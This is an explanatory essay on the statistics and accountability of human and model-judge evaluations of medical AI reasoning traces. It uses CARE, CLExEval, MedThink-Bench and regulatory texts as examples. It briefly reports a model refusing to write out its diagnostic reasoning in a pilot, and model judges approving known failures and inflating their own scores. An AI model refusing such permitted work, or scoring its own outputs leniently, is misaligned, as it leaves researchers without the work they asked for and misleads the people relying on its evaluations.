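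A tie can also mean that the rater did not know which output was better. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients from two systems in 41 scenarios. One, a specialist in digestive diseases, marked 22 scenarios as "comparable", mostly outside that specialty. In the other 19, the specialist's agreement with the other two physicians was much higher. Counting the 22 ties as evidence of equal quality would have treated the rater's lack of knowledge as similarity between the systems.

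Researchers can separate these meanings by offering "equally good" and "I can't judge" as separate answers. They should report wins, ties and losses as shares of all items, as *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) does for 100 dialogues. Five raters voted on each dialogue, and a 2–2–1 split counted as a tie.

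## What few cases and few raters can establish

If Du and colleagues repeated CARE's human evaluation with the same nine raters and 35 new cases, the pass rate would change, because some cases suit the system better than others. It would also change if they kept the cases and recruited nine new raters. If individual raters' pass rates typically differed from the average by about 10 percentage points, the average of nine new raters could easily be three or four points higher or lower. A single percentage doesn't show either kind of uncertainty, and the usual confidence interval accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of cases.

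### The interval around one pass rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. For a pass rate *p* from *n* independent judgments, most papers use

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

This formula works badly when *n* is small or *p* is close to 100%. If all 35 traces pass, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never fails. If 34 pass, the upper limit is 103%.

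The Wilson interval avoids these results. It contains every true pass rate that would make the observed count unsurprising:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

CARE's pass rate of 82.14% is closest to 29 passes out of 35. The Wilson interval for that count runs from 67% to 92%, so the system's true pass rate could be anywhere in that range. For 35 out of 35, the interval runs from 90% to 100%.

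The usual formula for a confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the formula works for tests with thousands of questions but usually produces intervals that are far too narrow for small, specialized ones. They advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. If the true pass rate is 95% and a study has 35 cases, all 35 traces will pass in about 17% of studies, and the formula will give each of those studies an interval of zero width. Its 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only 83% of the time, compared with 97% for the Wilson interval.

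### CARE's gap under three assumptions

CARE's pass rate was 8.2 percentage points higher with GPT-5 as coordinator than with GPT-4o. Since the paper doesn't give the counts, the uncertainty in that gap depends on what one assumes about them. A standard method combines the Wilson intervals of the two pass rates. If *d* is the gap, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits for each version, then

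lower limit = d − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper limit = d + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²).

With 35 independent judgments per version, the Wilson intervals are 66.5% to 91.4% for GPT-5 and 57.6% to 85.6% for GPT-4o. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o could be anywhere from −11 to +27 points, so GPT-4o might be the better coordinator.

If all nine raters judged all 35 cases, there were 315 judgments per version. The nine judgments of each trace are not independent, because most raters will fail a trace with an obvious error, so the ninth judgment adds little to the first eight. Treating all 315 as independent would shrink the interval to between +2 and +15 points and make the gap appear statistically significant.

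The within-case correlation, ρ, measures how alike the verdicts on one case are. Let *v* be the variance of a single judgment, p(1 − p). The average of *m* judgments on a case has *m* variance terms and m(m − 1) terms for pairs of raters, each equal to ρv:

variance = (mv + m(m − 1)ρv) / m² = (v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of judgments divided by this factor. The 315 judgments count in full if ρ is 0, but count as only 35 if ρ is 1, which means the raters always agree. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4, and the effective sample size is about 93.

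| Assumption about each version | Effective sample size | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 35 independent judgments | 35 | −11 to +27 |
| 315 independent judgments | 315 | +2 to +15 |
| 315 judgments with a within-case correlation of 0.3 | 93 | −4 to +20 |

Even a small correlation makes the gap statistically insignificant. If the 315 judgments were independent, the gap would be 2.5 times its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance), and significance requires at least 1.96 times. The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, so the gap stays significant only if the design effect is no more than (2.5/1.96)², or about 1.62. Since the design effect is 1 + 8ρ, the correlation ρ can be no more than about 0.08.

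A correlation that low would itself be a bad sign. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the within-case correlation nearly equals chance-corrected agreement. At CARE's pass rate, two raters with a correlation of 0.08 would agree on about 73% of traces, only slightly more than the 71% expected by chance. The gap is therefore significant in this calculation only if the raters barely agreed about which traces were flawed. The correlation of 0.3 corresponds to agreement on about 79% of traces, which would not make the panel unusually consistent.

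These calculations treat the two versions as if they had separate cases and raters. Pairing them on the same cases would give a tighter interval. If verdicts on the two versions' traces for the same case had a correlation of 0.2, the third interval in the table would narrow to roughly 0 to +16 points, which is on the edge of significance.

Differences between raters, by contrast, widen the interval, because some raters may particularly like one version's style. In Stinard's study, the new system's lead ranged from 2 to 36 points depending on the physician. If the true gap between versions varied across potential CARE raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, the paired interval would widen again, to about −2 to +19.

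### How large a study the gap would need

Researchers can calculate before a study how likely it is to detect a difference of a given size. This probability is called power, and the usual target is 80%. The number of independent traces needed for each system is about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 7.85 comes from requiring 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. For CARE's two pass rates, this gives 396, or about 400 traces per system. With 35 independent judgments per version, the power is only about 13%. With an effective sample size of 93, it is 27%.

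A study this small also tends to overestimate the differences it detects. With 35 independent judgments per version, a measured gap must be at least about 19 points to be significant. If the true gap is 8.2 points, every significant result in the right direction will be more than twice as large as the true gap.

Extra raters reduce the number of cases needed, but at a high price in judgments. With a within-case correlation of 0.3, the requirements for 80% power are:

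| Raters per trace | Cases needed per system | Judgments needed per system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 396 | 396 |
| 3 | 212 | 636 |
| 9 | 150 | 1,350 |

At four minutes per trace, the last row requires 90 hours of reading per system and the first requires 26. But researchers can't measure agreement with only one rater per trace, so they would normally have several people judge at least some of the traces. A paired design could need fewer cases than the table shows.

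### Treating raters as a sample

Radiologists have dealt with this problem for decades. When they test whether a new kind of scan or a computer aid improves diagnosis, they often run a multi-reader, multi-case study. Typically, every radiologist reads every case both ways, for example with and without the aid. The analysis treats the radiologists, like the cases, as a sample from a larger population, because a hospital wants to know whether the aid will help its own radiologists, not just those in the study.

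Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, takes the same approach. A student's exam score depends partly on which questions came up and which examiner marked them. The theory divides the variation in scores into parts and calculates how each shrinks as a study grows. When every rater judges every case, the variance of one system's pass rate is

variance = V_case / n_case + V_rater / n_rater + V_rest / (n_case × n_rater).

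V_case measures how much the pass rate varies from case to case, and V_rater measures how much it varies from rater to rater. V_rest measures all other variation, including one rater's peculiar reaction to one trace. The same formula applies to a gap between two systems, with each term measuring variation in the gap instead of the pass rate.

In this invented example, the pass rate is about 82%, V_case is 0.045, V_rater is 0.009 and V_rest is 0.096. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

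| Design | Judgments | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 35 cases, nine raters | 315 | ±10.0 |
| 70 cases, nine raters | 630 | ±8.3 |
| 35 cases, 18 raters | 630 | ±8.6 |
| 315 cases, nine raters | 2,835 | ±6.7 |
| 35 cases, 81 raters | 2,835 | ±7.4 |
| 105 cases, nine raters, three of them on each case | 315 | ±8.2 |

The margin can't fall below about 6.2 points with nine raters, however many cases they judge, or below 7.0 with 35 cases, however many people judge them. Adding cases helps most when the traces vary widely in quality, and adding raters helps most when some people are much stricter than others. As the last row shows, researchers can often improve a study without collecting more judgments. Spreading the same 315 judgments over three times as many cases reduces the margin about as much as doubling the panel's work on a fully crossed design.

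Researchers who want to describe only the nine people on their panel can leave out the rater term, which reduces the margin for the first design to 7.8 points. But a reader who cares about clinicians in general needs the wider margin, and even that is slightly too narrow, because nine people give only a rough idea of how much raters differ.

The best number of raters per case also depends on the cost of preparing a case. If raters are about equally strict, preparation takes time *C* and each judgment takes time *c*, the most efficient number is

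m = √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

Suppose a specialist needs 30 minutes to write the required facts for each case and a rater needs four minutes to judge a trace. If the correlation between raters on the same case is 0.3, about four raters per case is best. When cases need almost no preparation, as in a true-or-false evaluation of public test questions, one or two raters are enough.

AI evaluations face the same trade-off when many test items come from the same source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) addresses this trade-off in planning the precision of language model evaluations from earlier results. A team comparing medical AI systems can estimate the within-case correlation from a pilot study, or from another team's published verdicts, before deciding how many cases to collect.

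### Errors too rare to appear

A pass rate says little about errors that are rare but dangerous, such as a trace that recommends a drug to which the patient is allergic. If such errors occur at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

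If a panel finds no dangerous error in 35 traces, the system's true rate of dangerous errors could still be as high as 8%, or about one in 12 traces, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 1% at the same confidence, researchers need 299 cases without a dangerous error, and to rule out 0.1% they need 2,995. Having nine raters review the same 35 cases does not help much, because it adds no new cases in which an error could occur.

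These numbers hold only if raters notice every dangerous error. If they notice 60%, the limit for 35 clean cases rises from 8% to 14%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes 498 cases. CARE's sample was also limited because it excluded wrong answers, which many dangerous errors probably lead to.

### What a small panel does well

A small panel is much better at discovering errors than at measuring how often they occur. An error that affects 10% of traces has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in 35 cases, and one that affects 5% has an 83% chance. A developer who learns from nine raters that the system confuses left and right can start fixing the problem without knowing exactly how often it happens.

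Small panels can also test the evaluation itself. *CLExEval* ran a pilot on five cases before its main study and found that GPT-5.1-chat, an OpenAI model, refused to write out its diagnostic reasoning step by step. It also revised its scoring rubric after a pilot and comments from senior clinicians.

Small samples can reveal very large differences. If one system's true pass rate is 95% and another's is 60%, a comparison of 35 independent traces from each will find a significant difference about 97% of the time. Such a comparison can be useful early in development, when a team wants to know whether a new design is clearly worse.

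### Thousands of scores from 40 cases

*CLExEval* shows how a human evaluation can be large in one sense and small in another. Ajmal M. and colleagues report 5,600 scores, but all of them come from the same 40 rare cases. With five versions of each case, two models, seven qualities and two raters per trace, the count is

40 × 5 × 2 × 7 × 2 = 5,600.

The abstract describes these as "expert-physician annotations". According to the appendix, the panel was two licensed physicians and two senior interns with four and a half years of medical education. The four worked in pairs and together spent an estimated 1,000 hours creating and scoring the data.

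Of the two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.867 out of 1, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a smaller model trained for medicine, averaged 0.699. The reported test statistic is possible only if the test treated thousands of scores as separate observations. Each source case produced 70 scores per model, so the effective sample size was much smaller. At worst, the 70 scores from a case would contain no more information than one score, leaving 40 independent observations per model.

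This hardly matters for the overall difference, which would be more than three times its standard error even with 40 observations per model. But the difference in the precision of the diagnosis, 0.713 versus 0.654, would be smaller than its standard error with that many observations. The 5,600 scores can therefore be enough to establish the overall difference but too few to establish the difference in precision.

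Communication and diagnostic precision diverged as clues were removed, and the correlation between them was only 0.48. GPT-4o-mini's explanations never scored below 0.50 for depth of justification, even when the diagnosis was wrong. HuatuoGPT-o1's explanations more often got visibly worse when it failed to find the answer, which makes its errors easier to notice.

### How model judges handled known failures

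The 1,000 hours of work make model judges appealing. A model judge can read thousands of traces overnight, which would solve the shortage of cases if its verdicts were good enough.

Ajmal M. and colleagues gave four such judges 142 known failures, which were outputs that the panel had scored 0.25 or less. They counted a score of 0.75 or more from a judge as approval. Two judges did not give a valid score for a few of the outputs.

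| Judge | Failures approved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 126 of 142 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 of 138 | 100.0% |

In the stomach blockage case, HuatuoGPT-o1's trace even included the claim that surgery had confirmed the wrong location. The panel scored the diagnosis 0, but the automated judges gave it full marks although they had been given the correct diagnosis.

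As a judge, GPT-4o-mini approved 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the failures in differential reasoning (weighing one possible diagnosis against others). This is probably because it could compare a diagnosis with the correct one but had no such reference for the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini also scored its own outputs 0.05 higher than the other judges did, and HuatuoGPT-o1 scored its own 0.10 higher.

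The sample contained only failures, so the results don't show how often these small models would correctly accept good traces. But a judge that approves every failure adds nothing to an evaluation, even if it grades many traces.

### Giving the judge an expert's reasoning

Model judges evaluate reasoning traces much better when they can compare them with expert reasoning. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions. Two physicians independently annotated each question with the reasoning steps it required, and a third settled disagreements.

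The judge, again GPT-4o-mini, received a question, a model's reasoning and one expert step at a time, and checked whether the reasoning supported that step. The score was the share of expert steps that the reasoning supported, much like the reasoning recall in *MedCaseReasoning*. For comparison, the same judge also scored the reasoning without seeing the expert steps, deciding how many steps the question needed.

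Medical experts scored the reasoning of the same 12 models. Their scores correlated at 0.68 to 0.87 with those of the judge that had the expert steps, but at only 0.01 to 0.27 with those of the judge that didn't. The judge without the steps also scored the models far too high, with averages between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. In the version published in 2026, Zhou and colleagues report that the judge with expert steps needed only 1.4% of the time that human evaluation took.

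The choice of judge still mattered. Seven larger models gave one set of answers average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small Llama models gave the same answers averages between 0.70 and 0.89. A team that uses a very small judge to save money may therefore get a much higher score for the same reasoning.

The judge's close match with experts shows only that they agreed on whether a trace contained the steps on a list, which is easier to check than finding an error that nobody has described in advance. As with reasoning recall, false statements don't lower the reasoning score. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, received the highest reasoning score from both the experts and the judge but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 answered 69.2% correctly and scored lower for reasoning.

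This method therefore extends a panel's work to more models but not to more questions. Once physicians have written the steps for 500 questions, a judge can score any number of new models on them at little cost, but each additional question requires more work from the physicians.

### When models can veto physicians

In MedThink-Bench, physicians provided the reference and a model applied it, whereas *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models influence over the reference. The benchmark tests whether AI systems can find errors in medical reasoning, using 6,500 test questions, each with a correct chain of reasoning and one with planted errors. Eighty-six physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the material and corrected both faulty reasoning and labels that marked the wrong step as an error.

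Three AI models then voted on the physicians' corrections. Zheng and colleagues adopted a correction if at least two models supported it, and otherwise removed the question. The models never rewrote a physician's label, but their votes excluded 1,600 of 14,981 reviewed questions, or about 11%.

Zheng and colleagues introduced the vote to guard against the subjectivity of individual reviewers. This is a reasonable concern, since two physicians who independently labelled the same 5,763 steps agreed on 84.7% of them (a kappa of 0.69). But the vote can't distinguish a physician's mistake from a valid observation that the models failed to recognise, so it may have removed some of the questions on which the physicians' knowledge most exceeded the models'. GPT-5.4 was one of the voters and later scored best of the 20 models that Zheng and colleagues prompted to find errors. Its score may reflect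 its ability, but the vote could also have favoured questions on which it agreed with the labels. Zheng and colleagues published the original annotations and the votes, so other researchers can check how much the exclusions matter.

The physicians' review improved the data. When Zheng and colleagues trained a small model to find errors, training on the reviewed version raised the share of bad steps it caught from 70.1% to 76.7% and reduced the share of correct chains it wrongly flagged from 5.6% to 2.1%.

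The benchmark is also better evidence about newer judges than *CLExEval* is. GPT-5.4 caught 79.0% of the flawed steps and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 82.5%, without an expert's list of steps. But a judge can also have a high catch rate because it rejects most steps. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, caught 85.7% of the flawed steps but accepted only 15.9% of the correct ones.

Zheng and colleagues handled the uncertainty in the physicians' agreement well by using a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole questions at random, with all their steps, and recalculates the agreement each time. The spread of the results gives an interval of 83.7% to 85.8% around the 84.7% agreement, slightly wider than if the 5,763 steps had been independent. A study like CARE's could do the same by drawing whole cases with all their verdicts.

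### Correcting many model judgments with a few human ones

Researchers don't have to choose between a small panel and an unreliable judge. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference uses the judge on a large sample and a panel on a small one to measure and remove the judge's average error. Let the judge score *N* traces, and let people and the judge both score another *n*. If *f* is the judge's verdict and *y* is the human one, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the estimated pass rate is

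(1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f).

A small set of human ratings can be used to correct an automated judge's pass rate on a large sample. The correction is the average difference between the raters and the judge on the traces that both scored. Suppose the judge passes 88% of 2,000 traces. On another 100 traces, it passes 89% and the raters pass 78%. The judge's pass rate is 11 points higher than the raters', so the corrected estimate is 88 − 11 = 77%.

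How much the judge helps depends on how often it disagrees with people. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

Suppose that, in the 100 traces with human verdicts, the judge passed 14 that the raters failed and failed three that they passed. The margin of error is then ±7.9 points, compared with ±8.1 for the human verdicts alone, so the 2,000 model verdicts barely narrow it. Now suppose a better judge passes 80% of the 2,000 traces and, among the 100, passes only three that the raters failed and fails only one that they passed. The margin falls to ±4.3 points, which would take about 360 human verdicts without the judge.

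A judge that passes everything, as HuatuoGPT-o1 did with the known failures, doesn't change the estimate. Its pass rate is 100%, and the correction subtracts the share of traces that people failed, leaving the human pass rate and its margin of error. A refinement of the method multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight that is low when the judge is poor, so that a poor judge doesn't make the estimate less precise than the human verdicts alone.

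The correction works only if the traces people rate are a random sample of the same kind of traces the judge scores. If people rate only correct answers while the judge scores all of them, the correction will be wrong. Each system also needs its own correction, because a judge may score one system's style more generously. The human part of the calculation must still account for the within-case correlation and differences between raters.

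Even a perfect correction brings the estimate closer to the raters' opinion, which isn't necessarily the truth. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, which compared AI answers to 50 questions about mouth cancer, written with and without access to the German clinical guideline. Three experts and a model judge found nearly the same improvement in accuracy from the guideline, 0.61 and 0.64 points on a five-point scale. But 98.5% of the time, the experts could tell which answers had used the guideline, even after the researchers had removed the citations, so they may have expected those answers to be better.

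Vollmer and colleagues treat the judge's strong correlation with the experts (0.81) as a sign that the two scored similarly, not as proof that the judge was free of the experts' bias. They give more weight to measures that needed no judge, such as whether the answers' citations matched the passages retrieved from the guideline. If raters and judge both favour a certain style, thousands of extra verdicts will make the result look more precise without reducing the bias.

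Within those limits, a comparison like CARE's could need far fewer human-judged traces. With the better judge from the example, and equally accurate verdicts on both versions, about 115 human-judged traces per version, instead of about 400, would give an 80% chance of detecting an 8.2-point gap. Even 115 is more than three times the number of cases the raters saw.

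## From a pass rate to a claim of accountability

Du and colleagues treat accountability as an advantage separate from accuracy. On the closed-ended questions in VQA-RAD, they report 78.9% accuracy for CARE and 88.2% for an earlier system called FAVP. They say that FAVP had about 20 times as much training, and that CARE's evidence-supported reasoning provides better accountability, which they call vital in real-world applications. They measure this advantage with the two pass rates from the human evaluation, but the paper's main text does not define accountability.

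### What accountability means

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085, William I of England ordered property holders to count what they owned. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) traces how the term later spread until it resembled "a dustbin filled with good intentions". For studying public institutions, he defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

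The actor is a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body. Consequences range from a fine to bad publicity. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act on it. The actor doesn't have to be penalised each time, but Bovens argues that if no consequence is possible, the actor is only providing information.

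Suppose a radiologist overlooks fluid on a chest X-ray and the patient gets worse. A hospital review board asks the radiologist to explain the reading, looks at the image, and asks why nobody ordered a second view. It can then restrict the radiologist's work or refer the case to the licensing authority. This process meets the whole definition of accountability. If the radiologist had instead posted an explanation online, nobody could have demanded an answer to a follow-up question.

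People often use four related terms in place of accountability. The example in the table is an AI system that reported fluid on the left when it was on the right.

| Term | Meaning | Example after the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Outsiders can obtain information | The hospital publishes the system's error rate. |
| Explainability | People can get an understandable reason for an answer | A clinician reads that the left angle looked blunt to the system. |
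| Traceability | Someone can reconstruct how an answer came about | Logs identify the image, the model version and the doctor who signed the report. |
| Liability | Someone has a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty | The manufacturer compensates the patient. |
| Accountability | Someone must explain the conduct to a forum that can judge it and act | The head of radiology answers to a review board that can suspend the system. |

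Bovens calls transparency a prerequisite for accountability because a forum needs information, but publishing information does not guarantee that a forum will examine it. Explainability and traceability also help a forum ask better questions. Liability is one possible consequence, although an insurer can settle a claim without anyone explaining what went wrong.

### The argument, premise by premise

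Du and colleagues go from the pass rates to "superior clinical accountability" in a single sentence. Written out in full, the argument needs at least five premises:

1. Raters accepted most of the traces.
2. The accepted traces are sound.
3. A sound trace lets a clinician check the answer.
4. Clinicians do check.
5. Someone answers for the result.

A pass rate is direct evidence about the first premise. CARE's 82.14% supports it fairly well despite the small sample, since even the lower end of the interval for 35 cases, 67%, is most of the traces. This support covers only traces that accompany correct answers.

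Whether the accepted traces are sound depends on the raters' errors as well. If *s* is the share of all judged traces that are sound, *a* is the acceptance rate and *q* is the pass rate, then

share of accepted traces that are sound = s·a / q.

If CARE's raters accept 95% of sound traces and catch 80% of flawed ones, about 96% of the traces they accept are sound. If they instead catch only 40% of flawed traces, that figure falls to 73%. The pass rate therefore supports the second premise only when researchers have also measured the catch rate.

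A pass rate cannot show that a trace lets a clinician check the answer. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026) describes three steps for checking an AI recommendation that cites research. The physician confirms that the sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, then that the AI has interpreted them properly, and finally that the conclusion follows for this patient. The first step is straightforward, but the last can require the physician to work through the whole argument again, even when every citation is correct.

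Testing this premise requires a user trial that includes wrong answers. Researchers could randomly assign clinicians to see CARE's answers alone or with their traces. At CARE's accuracy, about 225 of 1,000 answers would be wrong. Suppose clinicians who see only the answers reject 90 of the wrong ones and 39 of the right ones. If those who also see the traces reject 135 wrong answers and still only 39 right ones, the traces help. If they reject only 68 wrong answers because the traces are persuasive, the traces do harm, and researchers could not have detected this from a high pass rate. Researchers could also test whether the written reasoning adds anything by showing a third group only the answer and the outlined region.

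Even if clinicians can check answers in a trial, they may not do so at work. If they opened the trace for 40% of answers, rejected 60% of the wrong answers when they did, and accepted everything else, they would stop 54 of the 225 errors. Usage logs can show how often clinicians open a trace, and an audit can compare a random sample of signed reports with the original images. Incident records can show whether errors that harmed patients got past someone who had the trace. Clinicians can also miss errors in what they read. Ashoo cites a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher.

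Assigned duties are the evidence that someone answers for the result. A hospital policy or a contract should name the person who receives complaints about the system, the people who must respond, and the body that can suspend its use. Records of past complaints would show whether these people carry out their duties. CARE's developers restrict it to research, so no one yet has such duties for its answers about patients.

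This last premise can be true when the others are false. If a system gives answers without traces, its manufacturer may still have to explain the system's errors to a regulator that can take it off the market. Conversely, a hospital could run a system with excellent traces and have nobody responsible for complaints, and a patient could not tell this from a pass rate of 100%.

### The case for calling CARE accountable

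The best defence of Du and colleagues' wording is that CARE's traces give a reviewer something specific to contest. A clinician who is given just the answer "left" can only agree or disagree with it. CARE also gives the name of the structure it looked for, an outline on the image, a confidence score and written reasoning. If the outline surrounds the wrong lung, the clinician can see that in seconds without knowing how the software drew it.

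Reviewers would have errors to find. Du and colleagues measured the overlap between CARE's outlines and the correct ones with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The average was 73.4%. At that score, two outlines of 1,000 pixels each share 734 pixels, and each has 266 pixels outside the other. The average probably also includes some outlines of the wrong structure, because the first model does not always propose the right name.

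CARE's design also helps with what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, outsiders struggle to tell who should answer for it. If a hospital used a system like CARE, OpenAI would supply the coordinator, other developers would supply the models that Du and colleagues adapted, hospital managers would choose the product, and a clinician would sign the report. A review board given only a wrong answer would have little idea where to start.

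A CARE trace shows what each model contributed. In the published example where the coordinator replaced a correct answer with a hallucinated one, the trace shows that the answering model was right. A board could ask the people who chose the coordinator why they let it overrule a specialized model. The coordinator changes about 8% of answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong, which is often enough to justify a routine check. The hospital could require a radiologist to review every case where the two models disagreed.

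On this reading, "clinical accountability" means that CARE makes it easier to hold people to account. This claim is reasonable but narrower than the paper's wording suggests. Its support comes more from the design of the traces than from how many of them the raters accepted. The gap between the two pass rates doesn't support it, because both versions share that design.

### Why the raters were not a forum

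The nine raters passed judgment, which is one part of Bovens's definition of accountability, by marking traces true or false on a website. But they could not ask Du and colleagues why an outline was in the wrong place, and the researchers had no duty to respond when a trace failed. The raters could not impose consequences either, and the only stated effect of a failure was a lower number in a table. Bovens has a similar doubt about the panels that some public agencies set up to answer to citizens, because many of these panels lack the power to judge or sanction.

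The study also had no actor who could be held accountable. The explanation came from a group of models, which cannot owe anyone an explanation or lose a licence. The developers could do both, but the raters did not judge their conduct.

ICLR's reviewers came closer to being a forum, because they can question authors and recommend rejection, and authors who want to publish have a strong reason to answer. But the reviewers assess a paper and have no authority over how a hospital uses the system.

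A defender of the study could fairly reply that the raters were never meant to be a forum, and that a pass rate could still help a hospital board predict how its own doctors would receive CARE's explanations. A drug regulator similarly relies on results from trial participants, who are not the regulator. But accountability mostly operates after something has gone wrong, so a board would spend much of its time on wrong answers, and Du and colleagues had the raters judge only traces behind right ones.

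A hospital could give a panel like this the missing powers through its contract with the supplier. Five staff radiologists might review 50 traces a month, including every reported error, and could still judge each one true or false. The supplier would have 14 days to explain each failed trace in writing, and the hospital could suspend the system if the explanations were inadequate.

### What medical boards and regulators require

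The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the authorities that license and discipline doctors in the United States. In April 2024, its delegates adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* as guidance for those boards. The policy makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and for any resulting harm. State boards are forums in Bovens's sense because they can demand an explanation from a physician and take away a licence, but they have no authority over the software.

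FSMB expects a physician who follows an AI recommendation to be able to give a reason. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who rejects the recommendation should document why. When the software is too complex for anyone to explain step by step, the physician should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output and explain why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care. A sound trace could help with both, but the physician remains responsible whether the trace is good, poor or missing.

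The World Medical Association likewise leaves ultimate clinical responsibility with the physician. These policies assign responsibility for the result without showing that the person responsible can check it. Clinicians miss many AI errors, so a physician could be fully responsible for a mistake that few colleagues would have noticed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software rather than the doctor. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs that advise clinicians fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA (2026) issued the current version on January 29, replacing one from January 6. It is not binding, but it interprets a statute under which software must meet all four of these criteria to escape regulation as a device:

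- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion resembles the claim that a trace lets a clinician check the answer. To meet it, developers are advised by the FDA to describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show which relevant patient information is missing, such as a test result. A reasoning trace could supply the details about the patient, but not the evidence from clinical studies. Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the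 criterion, because the clinician would not have time for a proper review.

CARE would fail the first criterion because it analyses medical images, however good its traces were. In an FDA example, software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis can avoid device regulation, but it is a device if it also analyses the image to produce the findings.

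The FDA also considers automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion. This includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt, which a trace does little to prevent. If nobody asks CARE about a nodule, a sound trace about fluid gives the clinician no reason to look for one. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to show that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. Such tests could provide evidence about users, which a pass rate does not.

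The European Union's AI Act has rules on both human oversight and explanation. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A pass rate does not measure whether people can check a system in these ways or whether anyone has been assigned to do so.

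Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It applies to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including emergency patient triage. It does not cover imaging software that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device.

The oversight duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so a commercial system like CARE would probably have until August 2028. The Omnibus postponed the sections of the Act containing Articles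 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, which is in one of the postponed sections.

None of these rules sets a minimum pass rate for reasoning traces or a minimum number of raters. Article 14 requires a specific number of people only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A developer therefore cannot cite a figure like 82.14% as meeting a legal threshold, and a regulator that wanted to use such a figure would first have to decide which cases, raters and pass rule to require.

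### Records built for an audit

A forum that investigates an error months later needs a record of what the system did. *TRACE* ("Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence"; Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard format for records of AI reasoning. "Typed" means that the record states what kind of claim the system is making, because different kinds need different evidence. For example, "patients with this finding often have fluid" needs less evidence than "draining the fluid will help this patient".

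The format comes with one operating rule, that the system may make no lasting change without a record. It cannot store a memory or approve a plan until a record exists and carries a verdict. The record also contains the evidence, the tests performed, and anything that failed or is missing. An invented and much simplified record for the chest X-ray might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
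| Claim | There is fluid on the left. |
| Evidence | The left angle is blunt. |
| Link between evidence and claim | Fluid that collects in the angle blunts it. |
| Test performed | Comparison with the right angle, which is sharp |
| Missing evidence | An earlier X-ray, which could show that the blunting is an old scar |
| Verdict | Hold the report until someone checks for an earlier X-ray. |

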